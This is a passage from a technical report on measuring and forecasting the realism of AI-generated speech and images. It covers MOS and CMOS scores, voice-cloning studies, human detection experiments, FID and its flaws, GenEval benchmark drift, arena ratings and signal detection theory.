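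VALL-E brought speech close to the methods of language models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, used an existing audio codec, a program that compresses sound for transmission. It divides each second into 75 frames and represents each frame with eight codes, each of which has 1,024 possible values. Ten seconds of speech becomes 6,000 codes instead of 240,000 audio samples. To clone a voice, VALL-E goes through these steps:

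1. The codec converts a 3-second recording of the target speaker into codes.
2. The program places the transcript of that recording in front of the new text.
3. One network predicts the first code of each new frame in order, as if it were continuing the recording.
4. A second network adds the other seven codes, working through them one layer at a time but handling all the frames at once.
5. The codec converts the finished codes back into sound.

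The first code in each frame matters most, because it carries broad properties such as the speaker's identity. The later ones add fine detail.

VALL-E chose its codes at random in proportion to their probabilities, which made the output unstable. Restricting the choice to the most likely codes could make it loop endlessly. In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) restricted the choice by default but lifted the restriction whenever the chosen code had come up too often recently. They also made a faster version that predicted frames in groups, but listeners rated the version that predicted them one at a time higher.

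### The gap to a real voice

Van den Oord and colleagues tested WaveNet on 100 sentences that were not in its training data. Eight paid native speakers rated each clip in isolation, and the researchers discarded ratings from people who weren't wearing headphones, about 40% of the total. In English, the older concatenative system scored 3.86, WaveNet 4.21 and the real recordings 4.55. The gap between the best generated speech and a real voice therefore fell from 0.69 points to 0.34. In Mandarin it fell from 0.42 to 0.13.

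Fifteen months later, Shen and colleagues reported scores of 4.526 for Tacotron 2 and 4.582 for recordings of human speech, a gap of 0.056. On these figures, WaveNet halved the gap in English, and Tacotron 2 then cut the remaining gap by five-sixths.

Tacotron 2 accounts for only part of that second drop. Shen and colleagues also tested an updated WaveNet, which scored 4.341, or 0.241 below the recordings. Within that test, Tacotron 2 narrowed the gap from 0.241 to 0.056. The remaining 0.1 of the drop came from changes to WaveNet or from differences between the two tests, such as who listened and which sentences they heard. Raw scores vary even more between tests. The original Tacotron got 3.82 in its own paper and 4.00 in the later test. A record of speech quality should therefore use the gap to recordings rated in the same test, not the raw score.

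Even the gap between WaveNet and real speech reflects more than the quality of the generator. WaveNet's audio has only 256 amplitude levels, which is coarser than standard digital audio, and real speech reduced to the same 256 levels scored 4.46. That suggests about 0.09 of WaveNet's 0.34-point gap came from the audio format.

Tacotron 2 scored 4.526 on sentences from the same collection as its training data, 4.354 on a separate set of 100 test sentences and 4.148 on news headlines. The drops from the first score are about three and seven times the remaining gap between Tacotron 2 and recorded human speech. In the set of 100, Shen and colleagues counted 6 sentences with mispronunciations and 23 with unnatural rhythm, emphasis or pitch.

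### Why MOS had nothing left to record

In practice, the highest MOS a system can be expected to reach is that of a real recording, which was about 4.55 in these tests, rather than the maximum of 5. Tacotron 2 was already only 0.056 below the recordings, too close for the test to separate the two. The 95% margins of error were ±0.066 for Tacotron 2 and ±0.053 for the recordings. If we treat the two sets of ratings as independent, the margin of error for the gap is about ±0.085, so the true gap could be zero.

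Listeners could still hear a difference. When Shen and colleagues played generated and recorded clips side by side, the average of 800 ratings across 100 pairs was −0.270, with a margin of 0.155, a small but clear preference for the recordings. In their comments, listeners attributed this mainly to occasional mispronunciations.

Tan and colleagues explain that the disagreement arises because MOS listeners rate each clip alone, without comparing it with its counterpart. Some listeners are generous and some sentences are easy to read well, which adds noise to the average. These differences largely cancel out in a paired test.

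VITS, a speech generator from 2021, had a mean opinion score (MOS) of 4.49, against 4.52 for human recordings. The difference was not significant: the p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if the two were equally good, was 0.24. In the paired test, however, listeners rated VITS 0.19 points below the recordings, with a p-value of 0.0003. A forecaster who saw only the MOS figures would have wrongly concluded that generated speech had caught up with human speech.

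NaturalSpeech then scored 4.56 on MOS, against 4.58 for human recordings, and −0.01 on CMOS (p = 0.69). Each MOS figure had a margin of ±0.13. If those are the usual 95% margins, showing that a gap of 0.02 is real would take about 85 times as many ratings, or around 85,000 instead of 1,000. CMOS stayed useful a few years longer than MOS, but it has a ceiling too, because once a generator's score reaches zero, sounding more like a recording can't raise it.

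### From one studio voice to any voice

Every system discussed so far, except the two VALL-E generators, was scored on imitating a single speaker after training on about 24 hours of that person's speech. By 2022 that task was nearly solved, at least for ordinary read sentences.

Cloning an unfamiliar voice from a few seconds of audio is much harder. Researchers had been working on it since at least 2018, but quality fell sharply for speakers who were not in the training data. To address this, Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks from about 7,000 speakers. Earlier systems had used at most 600 hours. The audio had no transcripts, so the team generated them with speech-recognition software and accepted the errors.

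The new task also needed a new measure, similarity MOS, in which listeners rate from 1 to 5 how much a clip sounds like the target speaker. In a test with 40 LibriSpeech speakers, the best earlier cloning system available for comparison scored 3.45, VALL-E scored 4.38 and real recordings of the same people scored 4.50. Listeners preferred the recordings to VALL-E by 0.17 on naturalness. VALL-E also missed or repeated some words. When a speech recogniser transcribed its output, 5.9% of the words were wrong, compared with 2.2% for the recordings.

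A plot of CMOS by date that ignored the task would show −0.27 in 2017, −0.01 in 2022, −0.17 in 2023 and +0.03 in 2024. CMOS fell in 2023 for the same reason that image size fell when DALL·E appeared: researchers had moved to a harder task.

### What "human parity" means

Tan and colleagues define "human-level quality" as having no statistically significant difference in quality scores between generated speech and the corresponding recordings on a particular test set. A poor test makes this definition easier to meet. With five listeners and ten sentences, almost any decent generator would qualify. Tan and colleagues therefore also require at least 50 sentences, more than 20 native speakers judging each one, and side-by-side comparison.

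NaturalSpeech met this definition on LJSpeech, a public collection of recordings of one woman reading passages from non-fiction books. The claim didn't extend to expressive speech, long audiobooks or singing, which Tan and colleagues listed as future work. They let the judges exclude recordings in which the real speaker's rhythm was strange. With those recordings included, NaturalSpeech scored 0.09 higher than the human, so the result depends partly on how well she read.

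Chen and colleagues defined "human parity" differently, requiring VALL-E 2 to score better than real recordings on word accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the target speaker. They claimed this for LibriSpeech and VCTK, and stated that the conclusion rests only on those two collections.

On LibriSpeech, VALL-E 2 scored a CMOS of +0.033 for naturalness against the recordings, from 40 test cases. That margin is tiny given how much these scores vary between tests. Chen and colleagues retrained the original VALL-E for comparison and got −0.268, where Wang and colleagues had reported −0.17 on the same collection. The training data, listeners and prompts differed, but the gap between those two scores is about three times VALL-E 2's lead. I would read VALL-E 2's result as about equal to the recordings, not better. LibriSpeech also comes from the same volunteer audiobook project as VALL-E 2's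 training data, though from different speakers.

More oddly, listeners rated the clones as more similar to the speakers than real recordings of the same people, at 4.61 against 4.13. They were comparing each clip with the one recording that VALL-E 2 had imitated. A person's voice changes with mood, room and microphone, and Wang and colleagues had already found that VALL-E copies the emotion and echo of the recording it is given. A clone may therefore match that recording better than another sentence from the speaker does. Speaker-recognition software scored the real recordings higher, at 0.779 against 0.643 for the clones on a scale from −1 to 1.

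Results on VCTK show how much the choice of recordings can matter. The original VALL-E had already scored +0.04 on naturalness there, not significantly different from the recordings. Wang and colleagues attributed this mainly to VCTK's shorter sentences and to background noise in some of the real recordings. VALL-E's similarity score was only 3.81, against 4.29 for real speech, because the speakers had a range of accents that its training data lacked. A paper could have used this test to claim parity on naturalness, even though VALL-E was behind on similarity.

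### Whether listeners can tell

In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can identify generated speech, which quality ratings do not directly show. They had 529 listeners, 281 in English and 248 in Mandarin. The real clips came from one female reader in each language, and VITS generated the fakes from the same sentences. Some participants heard 20 clips one at a time, about half of them fake, and labelled each one. Others heard 20 pairs, each with a real and a fake version of the same sentence, and picked the fake.

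Participants who heard single clips were right 70.35% of the time. They caught 73% of the fakes, but also labelled about a third of the real clips as fake. Accuracy rose to 85.59% with pairs of clips. Guessing would give 50% in both formats. Results did not differ significantly between the two languages.

The English fakes used the same design and reader as the VITS system that Tan and colleagues had tested, but a different trained model. MOS ratings did not distinguish that system from real recordings, yet people who heard both versions of a sentence picked out the English fake about six times in seven. Similar MOS ratings are therefore weak evidence that people can't tell generated speech from real speech.

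Mai and colleagues also found that practice helped little. Playing listeners five known fakes before the test improved their performance by about 4 points, and letting them replay clips didn't help. Pooling many listeners' judgements improved performance greatly, bringing it close to that of a detector trained on the same voices. The clips evidently contained enough clues to identify fakes, but individual listeners used them unreliably.

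VITS was already an older system by then. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial cloning service from ElevenLabs, whose software produced a fake call from President Biden to New Hampshire voters in January 2024. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers and ran two experiments.

In the first, 304 listeners heard two clips with different words and decided whether they came from the same person. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of the pairs of real clips from the same person, 83.3% of the pairs of a real voice and its clone, and 11.1% of the pairs from two people with similar voices.

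In the second experiment, 300 other listeners heard single clips, half of them clones, and labelled each as real or AI-generated. They correctly labelled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, about 64% overall. That is about 14 points above chance, so this kind of test could still measure improvement in voice cloning in 2025, long after MOS had stopped being useful.

The newer generator probably accounts for some of the fall from 70% in 2023 to this 64%, but the speakers also differed. The 2023 study used a single professional-sounding reader per language, while the later one used 220 people who had recorded themselves through a website. Barrington and colleagues also cite earlier results of 80%, from a study with 107 speakers, and 73%. All four figures come from different voices, generators and listeners, so together they do not show a trend.

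*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 participants. Participants found fake political speeches harder to identify when the audio came from a text-to-speech generator than when a voice actor had recorded it.

Some psychologists have reported that generated faces can seem more human than real ones, an effect called hyperrealism. Lavan and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested for it in speech, using real voices, clones of those voices and AI voices that imitated nobody in particular. The clones sounded realistic, but no more so than the real voices. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors* (2025), a study of AI-voiced mindfulness exercises, suggests otherwise. Its participants were more likely to take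 the AI voices for human when the voices were unlabelled. The setting may have contributed, since people expect a slow, calm delivery from a mindfulness recording.

Lavan and colleagues used only voices that their listeners did not know. They point out that a clone may be less convincing to a partner or close friend of the speaker, and that musicians, phoneticians and people who often hear AI speech may be better at spotting it. Short training does not seem to produce this skill. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) found that it changed how listeners' brains responded to generated voices but did not make the listeners better at identifying them.

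Most of the scores in this record are for speech read aloud, often from books. Conversation may be harder to fake. Barrington and colleagues included answers to open-ended questions, and their listeners judged these unscripted clips more accurately than scripted ones. The listeners also judged longer clips more accurately. Clips in that study averaged about 5 seconds, while the fake Biden call lasted 40.

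## Choosing an automatic measure of quality

Papers on synthetic speech usually report listeners' ratings, while papers on generated images mostly rely on scores that a program computes. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) explained why they wanted such a score. They had paid people online to tell generated pictures from real ones, but the results depended on how the task was set up and how motivated the people were, and changed drastically once people got feedback on their mistakes. A program is cheap and consistent, and a forecaster can run it on any generator whose images survive, but its score may not track realism.

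### The Inception Score

Salimans and colleagues proposed using Inception, an existing network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. For each image $x$, the network returns a probability $p(y|x)$ for every category $y$. Averaging these over all the generated images gives $p(y)$, the overall mix of categories. The Inception Score is

$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\, \text{KL}\left(p(y|x)\,\Vert\,p(y)\right)\right)$$

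KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another. The score is high when the network gives one category a high probability for each picture and the pictures cover many categories.

Suppose there are only ten categories. A generator that draws all ten equally often, and so clearly that the network always gives one category a probability of 100%, scores 10. A generator that draws only dogs scores 1, however good the dogs are, because the probabilities for each picture are the same as the average across all its pictures. Pictures so vague that the network gives every category 10% also score 1.

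Salimans and colleagues found that the Inception score correlated well with human judgement, and recommended computing it on about 50,000 images. Its main weakness is that the calculation doesn't use real photographs, as Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) noted in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. A generator that had memorised one clear picture per category could get the maximum score. *Comparison and Analysis of Image-to-Image Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), a survey, adds that the score is sensitive to the network's weights and has known problems on pictures unlike those in ImageNet. The score is particularly unsuitable for portraits, because ImageNet has no category for faces and a set of perfect, varied portraits might not score well.

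### How FID works

Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to bring real images into the comparison. It uses a version of the same network but ignores the category labels. Instead it takes 2,048 numbers from a layer near the end of the network. These numbers, called features, record visual patterns that help the network tell categories apart. The calculation has four steps:

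1. Run the real images through the network and record the features of each.
2. Compute the mean of every feature, $m_w$, and the covariance matrix $C_w$, which records how much each feature varies and which ones rise and fall together.
3. Generate 50,000 images and compute $m$ and $C$ for them in the same way.
4. Compute the distance between the two sets of statistics:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

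Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and zero means that the two sets have identical means and covariances.

With a single feature, the formula shrinks to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in real photographs, and follows a bell curve. Three imaginary generators would score as follows:

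| Generated images | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred correctly, but too alike | 10 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| As varied as real images, but all shifted | 11 | 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Half at exactly 8, half at exactly 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The generators in the top two rows have different faults but the same score. A forecaster therefore can't tell from FID whether a generator's images became more convincing or more varied. The generator in the bottom row gets a perfect score even though most real images have values between 8 and 12 and none of its own do. This can happen because FID compares only the mean and covariance of the features. Those describe the distribution completely if it is bell-shaped (Gaussian), as Heusel and colleagues assumed.

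A generator that only copied its training photographs would also score close to zero. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) warn that such distances are not designed to detect memorisation, and advise researchers to search for copied images directly.

FID was still a clear advance on the Inception Score. Heusel and colleagues damaged a set of celebrity photographs in stages, either by adding noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls or black and white specks, or by replacing some of the photographs with ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily as each kind of damage increased, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction.

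FID scores can be compared only when they are measured on the same collection of images. When Heusel and colleagues trained the 2015 DCGAN design with their improved method, its best FID was 12.5 on celebrity faces and 57.5 on bedrooms, but this doesn't mean its faces were 4.6 times as realistic as its bedrooms.

### Why published FIDs are hard to compare

Even a perfect generator gets an FID above zero, because a finite sample never has exactly the right mean. For one feature, the expected squared error in the mean is the variance divided by the number of images. With a variance of 4, as in the example, the error is 0.04 for 100 images and 0.00008 for 50,000. FID sums these errors over 2,048 features. If every feature had this variance, errors in the means would add about 82 to the score at 100 images and 0.16 at 50,000. Errors in the covariances add more. Real features have different variances,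 which changes the size of the penalty, but a perfect generator still scores worse on a smaller sample.

Researchers compute FID with different sample sizes, sometimes within one paper. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, followed earlier work in using 30,000 photographs to score pictures made from text, and only 2,048 to score pictures made from a layout of labelled boxes. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) used 5,000 generated images for an experiment on ImageNet. Each choice is fine for ranking generators within one experiment, but a trend line through all three would mix differences in quality with differences in sample size. A variant of FID called FID∞ reduces the problem by estimating the score for an unlimited number of images.

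How the images are prepared also affects the FID. Inception normally takes pictures of 299 × 299 pixels, so a program has to resize all others first. Different resizing methods leave edges and fine texture slightly different, which changes the features. Cropping affects the result too, as does the choice of training or held-out photographs for the comparison. Resizing large portraits discards most of the fine detail, so two generators that differ only in how well they draw pores and eyelashes at 1024 × 1024 may get nearly the same FID.

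A forecaster should take all the scores in a series from one paper, or collect the images and recompute every score with the same program. Copying the best FID from each year's papers is quicker, but the resulting series can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the generators.

### Where FID and people disagree

A fresh set of real photographs would have an FID slightly above zero against the training set, for the sampling reasons above. A generator tuned closely enough to the training statistics can in principle score lower than those photographs. Since generated images can't be more realistic than real photographs, a drop in FID below the photographs' score can't mean greater realism, and a score of zero doesn't mean "indistinguishable from a photograph".

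Developers tune their models to FID. Heusel and colleagues ended training when the FID of their best models stopped falling, and Stein and colleagues used the settings with the lowest FID for every generator they tested. This is reasonable, but it makes FID partly a target and so a weaker measure of anything else.

People preferred SDXL's images to those of earlier Stable Diffusion models, even though SDXL had a worse FID. Podell and colleagues asked users to pick their favourite from four images, one from each of four versions of Stable Diffusion. SDXL with an extra refinement step won 48.44% of the choices and SDXL without it won 36.93%. Stable Diffusion 1.5 got 7.91% and version 2.1 got 6.71%. But SDXL had the worst FID of the three generations on COCO, a public collection of captioned everyday photographs. A forecaster who relied on FID would have concluded that Stability AI's models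 got worse in 2023.

The users chose the pictures they preferred, and SDXL's might have been more attractive without being more lifelike. This comparison therefore doesn't show whether FID fails as a measure of realism. Podell and colleagues thought that FID was unsuitable for text-to-image generators but still reasonable on ImageNet, because Inception was trained on ImageNet photographs.

Stein and colleagues tested realism directly and found that the problem extends to ImageNet. They collected images from 41 generators, each trained on one of four collections: ImageNet, bedrooms, portraits, or CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of ten kinds of object. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers on whether an image was real or generated. The researchers compared the share of wrong answers, which they call the human error rate, with 17 automatic measures.

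Participants made the most mistakes on images from diffusion models in every collection except the portraits, but FID often ranked GANs above these models. No common measure that used Inception's features correlated strongly with people's judgments of realism, except on the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures.

Stein and colleagues found that variety didn't explain why FID and human judges disagreed about diffusion models on ImageNet. FID also rewards variety, which people can't judge from single images, so diffusion models that made convincing but repetitive pictures would deserve a worse score. But when Stein and colleagues measured variety separately, they found, for instance, that GigaGAN was further from the variety of real photographs than most of the diffusion models, even though it had a better FID. They also found no sign that people were mistaking unusual real photographs for fakes.

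They attribute the problem to the Inception network instead. Heat maps showed that, in portraits, the regions that most affected the distance were typically outside the person's face. Inception had been trained to classify objects, and its features remained tied to whichever object category it assigned to the image.

Stein and colleagues proposed keeping the formula but replacing the network with DINOv2, which learned from a large and varied collection of pictures without category labels. Its features depend on a picture's overall structure as well as its main objects. With DINOv2, the distance agreed much better with the human error rate. Features from two other networks, CLIP and MAE, also agreed with people far better than Inception's did. So did features from DreamSim, a combination of three networks, except on ImageNet. Earlier researchers had proposed the SwAV network and a smaller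 CLIP model as replacements, but Stein and colleagues found both inferior.

This is strong evidence against using FID to compare GANs with diffusion models. FID would understate the gain in any forecast that covers 2021 and 2022, when the field moved from GANs to diffusion models. The evidence is weaker for faces, where people found the best-known types of generator about equally realistic. Stein and colleagues also left out generators trained on extra data, and none of their images was larger than 256 × 256, so DINOv2 still needs testing on big text-to-image systems. The new distance also gives more weight to realism than to variety. A diffusion model still scored very well with strong guidance, which makes its pictures more alike.

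### Scoring prompt adherence

None of these distances checks whether a picture matches its prompt. *GenEval* (2023), a benchmark by Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, does so with 553 short prompts. They ask for one object, two objects, a number of objects from two to four, a colour, a position, or two objects with a different colour each. A program then checks each picture in stages:

1. An object detector, which learned from COCO photographs, finds the objects, draws a box around each and traces its outline.
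2. For a counting prompt, the program compares the number of objects found with the number requested.
3. For a colour prompt, it hides the background around the object, and CLIP, a network that matches pictures with words, chooses the colour.
4. For a position prompt, it compares the coordinates of the boxes. If one object should be left of another, its box has to lie far enough to the left without overlapping the other too much.

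The rules can reject correct pictures. A suitcase under a table sits largely inside the table's bounding box, so the program may mark it wrong. The colour check can also fail on objects with holes, because the background shows through. Even so, when the benchmark came out, the program's verdicts matched human judgments on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the human judges were unanimous.

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether that agreement had lasted. They had three people judge every image from eight generators released between 2022 and 2025, 23,226 judgements in all. They also wrote a harder benchmark, GenEval 2, and had people judge images for half of it. The table gives their results, in per cent, for the prompts as originally worded.

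| Generator | Release year | GenEval, by program | GenEval, by people | GenEval 2, parts correct | GenEval 2, whole prompt correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 33.7 | 2.5 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 53.5 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 4.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 2024 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 64.5 | 14.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 2024 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 67.8 | 14.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2024 | 62.9 | 73.1 | 67.0 | 15.3 |
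| Bagel | 2025 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 71.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 81.4 | 92.4 | 82.0 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2025 | 75.4 | 93.1 | 84.4 | 31.0 |

Between Stable Diffusion 3 medium and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the program's score rose by 5.6 points and the human score by 17.9. People ranked Gemini first, but the program ranked it below Bagel and Qwen-Image. The program's errors were therefore large enough to hide most of a year's progress and change the order of the generators. Kamath and colleagues note that papers often claim improvements of only 2 or 3 points on this benchmark.

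They call this benchmark drift. The detector stayed the same while the generators changed. It had learned from photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. It recognised a table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled one by Bagel, a newer generator, as a bench.

A separate check gave a similar result. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making generators follow complicated prompts, used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 of its own images that GenEval's program had marked wrong. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them (84%) satisfied the prompt. This is weaker evidence than the human study, because another model did the judging and nobody rechecked the images that had passed.

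The problem with the human scores is that they have almost reached 100%. Developers often use a language model to expand a short prompt into a detailed one before generating the picture. With expanded prompts, the four generators in the table from FLUX.1-dev onwards all scored at least 94.8% with human judges. Expanding the prompts raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 73.1% to 95.3% without any change to the generator. A record of prompt adherence therefore has to include whether the prompts were expanded, or readers may credit the image generator with the language model's contribution.

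GenEval 2 leaves more room for scores to rise. Each of its 800 prompts contains three to ten parts, where a part is an object, a number, a property or a relation. One of the hardest describes "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Qwen-Image with expanded prompts had the best whole-prompt score, 35.8%, and scores on the longest prompts were close to zero. The generators had little trouble with objects and colours but struggled with counts, positions and actions such as chasing.

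The same pictures score much higher when judges mark each part of the prompt separately than when they mark the whole prompt right or wrong, and the choice of method also affects the shape of the trend. If a prompt has seven parts and mistakes are independent, a generator that gets 70% of parts right will get the whole prompt right about 8% of the time, since 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08. At 80% the figure is 21%, and at 90% it is 48%. Steady gains in the part score therefore produce accelerating gains in the whole-prompt score. A forecaster who sees a sudden rise in whole-prompt scores should check the part scores before looking for a breakthrough.

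Kamath and colleagues score images automatically with a model that answers questions about pictures. Their method, Soft-TIFA, asks one question for each part of the prompt, records the probability the model gives to the right answer, and averages these probabilities for the image. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63, but the geometric mean is 0.43, because one failure lowers it more. With the geometric mean, Soft-TIFA ranked a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time. Another method, which asks a single question about the whole prompt, did so 92.4% of the time.

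Despite that accuracy, the Soft-TIFA score isn't the percentage of images that are correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 44.6 from Soft-TIFA but 31.0 from people. Drift may also return. Kamath and colleagues tried three question-answering models released at different dates, and with the single-question method, each was less accurate on generators newer than itself. Splitting the prompt into parts reduced the decline, but the researchers don't promise that it will keep doing so. They advise against judges such as GPT-4o that run only on a company's servers, because the company can change or withdraw them.

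Random variation is a smaller concern, but it matters for small gains. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that a Soft-TIFA score from one image per prompt varies by about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. Averaging four images per prompt halves this variation. If two generators' scores each vary by 2.4 points, the difference between the scores varies by about 3.4, so a 2-point lead from one image per prompt is very weak evidence that either generator is better.

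### Ratings from votes

In an arena, a website shows a visitor two pictures made from the same prompt and asks which is better. Chatbot Arena collects such votes for language models, and *GenArena* (2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, cites a leaderboard for images from the company Artificial Analysis. A common way to turn the votes into ratings comes from chess. If generators A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the model predicts that A will win with probability

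$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

and the website chooses the ratings that best fit the votes. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

We can put the SDXL study on this scale if we assume that people have the same relative preferences when choosing among four pictures as when choosing between two. People chose the refined SDXL 6.1 times as often as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which corresponds to a lead of about 315 points. Version 1.5 would be about 29 points ahead of its successor, version 2.1.

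Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a rating of 1,200 is uninformative unless we know which other generators are on the list. If a website keeps the average at 1,000, an old generator's rating falls whenever a stronger one joins, even though the old generator's pictures haven't changed. To measure progress over several years, a forecaster needs old generators to stay in the pool, and needs to track the top generator's lead over one fixed generator instead of its raw rating.

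A vote also combines several judgements. Someone might prefer a picture because it has the right number of oranges, because it looks like a photograph or because the light is pretty. Kamath and colleagues helped their judges separate two of these judgements by asking first whether an image matched the prompt and then whether its objects were well formed. An arena normally records only which picture the voter preferred. Developers can therefore raise a model's rating without making its pictures more realistic, by using preference tuning, which trains the model further towards pictures that people like. Ratings can also keep rising after pictures pass for photographs, since voters can still prefer one flawless picture to another. This is useful for comparing products, but it makes realism harder to forecast from the ratings.

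Expert ratings can separate these qualities, but they cost more. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) describes an automatic judge trained on more than 130,000 images rated by 80 art-academy annotators, with at least three independent reviews per image. The judge scores five areas separately, and its rankings of generators agreed closely with those of senior experts. The benchmark comes from Qwen, which also develops image generators, so an outside check would be useful. The judge may also become less reliable as new generators appear.

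### A frozen detector as a yardstick

Drift makes a benchmark unreliable, but a forecaster can also measure it deliberately by running the same detector on newly generated images each year, without updating it, and recording the share it identifies. A falling share shows that generated images are becoming less like those the detector was trained on.

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, did this with pictures from the social network X. They used Community Notes, in which users add corrections to misleading posts, to select 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 classed as AI-generated. For comparison, they selected an equal number of authentic photographs posted with false captions, matched by year. They then ran six existing systems on all the images without further training.

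| System | Type | Generated images caught, early 2023 | Generated images caught, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | Specialised detector | 74.69% | 39.34% |
| BFree | Specialised detector | 70.66% | 41.73% |
| Gemma 3 | General model that reads images | 82.15% | 62.22% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | General model that reads images | 61.12% | 45.67% |

The other two systems, GPT-5-mini and a specialised detector called SPAI, also got worse. The share of authentic photographs that each system wrongly flagged stayed roughly stable, so the decline cannot be explained simply by the systems becoming less likely to flag any image, real or generated.

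RINE's detection rate also can't fall much further before it is no better than chance. RINE flagged 30.5% of authentic photographs over the whole period, and a detector that flagged images at random at that rate would catch 30.5% of the fakes. By late 2025, RINE's detection rate for generated images was only about 9 percentage points higher than the rate at which it flagged real ones.

Chrysidis and colleagues attribute the decline to the rapid evolution of generators, whose images have become more realistic and more varied in style. The data support the claim that the images changed but don't establish that they became more realistic to people, because specialised detectors often use faint traces that nobody can see. RINE could miss images from a new generator with an unfamiliar trace even if they showed hands with six fingers. All three specialised detectors missed an image in the study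 of the pope with a rainbow flag, while the general models identified it as generated, perhaps because the scene was so implausible. The specialised detectors correctly classified an image of former President Biden that the general models got wrong.

The mix of images may also have changed, since people on X used different tools in 2025 than in 2023 and may have used them for different subjects. The collection contains only images that somebody noticed and reported, so the most convincing fakes are probably missing. The labels came from keywords in the notes and from Gemma 3, which was also one of the systems tested. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 91% of the labels for AI-generated images.

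Retraining RINE on images from 2025 could separate these explanations. If it then identified most of them, the images would still contain detectable traces, and much of the fall would come from unfamiliarity. Showing the 2023 and 2025 images to the same group of people would test realism directly.

### Matching the measure to the forecast

FID is usable for forecasting one family of generators on one collection of images, such as GANs that make portraits, if the forecaster recomputes every score with the same program and sample size. A later section fits such a series for faces. The DINOv2 distance is better for forecasts that span GANs and diffusion models, with human tests at a few dates to check that it still agrees with human judgment.

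Forecasts of how well generated images will match complicated prompts should use GenEval 2 or a similar benchmark, and report scores for both the parts of each prompt and the whole prompt. Forecasters should keep the images so that when a better automatic judge appears, it can score the old images along with the new ones. This gives a consistent series instead of one assembled from several outdated judges. Having people check a sample from each year would show whether the new judge has also started to drift from human judgment.

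Arena ratings are useful for forecasting which product users will choose. The frozen detector is useful for forecasting how soon a moderation team will have to replace its software, because the speed of the decline matters more for that purpose than its cause. Neither measure is enough to forecast whether people will be able to tell a generated face from a photograph in a given year, which requires tests in which people try to do so.

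## Reading the studies of human detection

Researchers use two designs to test whether people can tell generated pictures from photographs. In the single-image design, the viewer sees one picture and answers "real" or "generated". In the paired design, the viewer sees one of each side by side and says which is which. Most papers report detection accuracy, which is awkward for a forecaster because it depends on both how well viewers separate the two kinds of picture and how readily they call anything fake. Accuracy is also higher for pairs, even when the pictures are equally convincing.

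### Sensitivity, bias and the advantage of pairs

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates skill from leaning. A hit is a generated picture that the viewer calls generated, and a false alarm is a real photograph that the viewer calls generated. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.25 for 60% and about 1.28 for 90%. A viewer who can't tell real pictures from generated ones labels both as generated equally often, so the two terms cancel and d′ is zero.

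Here are two imaginary viewers who judge equal numbers of real and generated pictures:

| | Viewer A | Viewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| d′ | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Viewer B distinguishes generated pictures from real ones about one and a half times as well as viewer A, but loses the advantage by calling most pictures generated. Without this tendency, which psychologists call response bias, viewer B would score about 65%.

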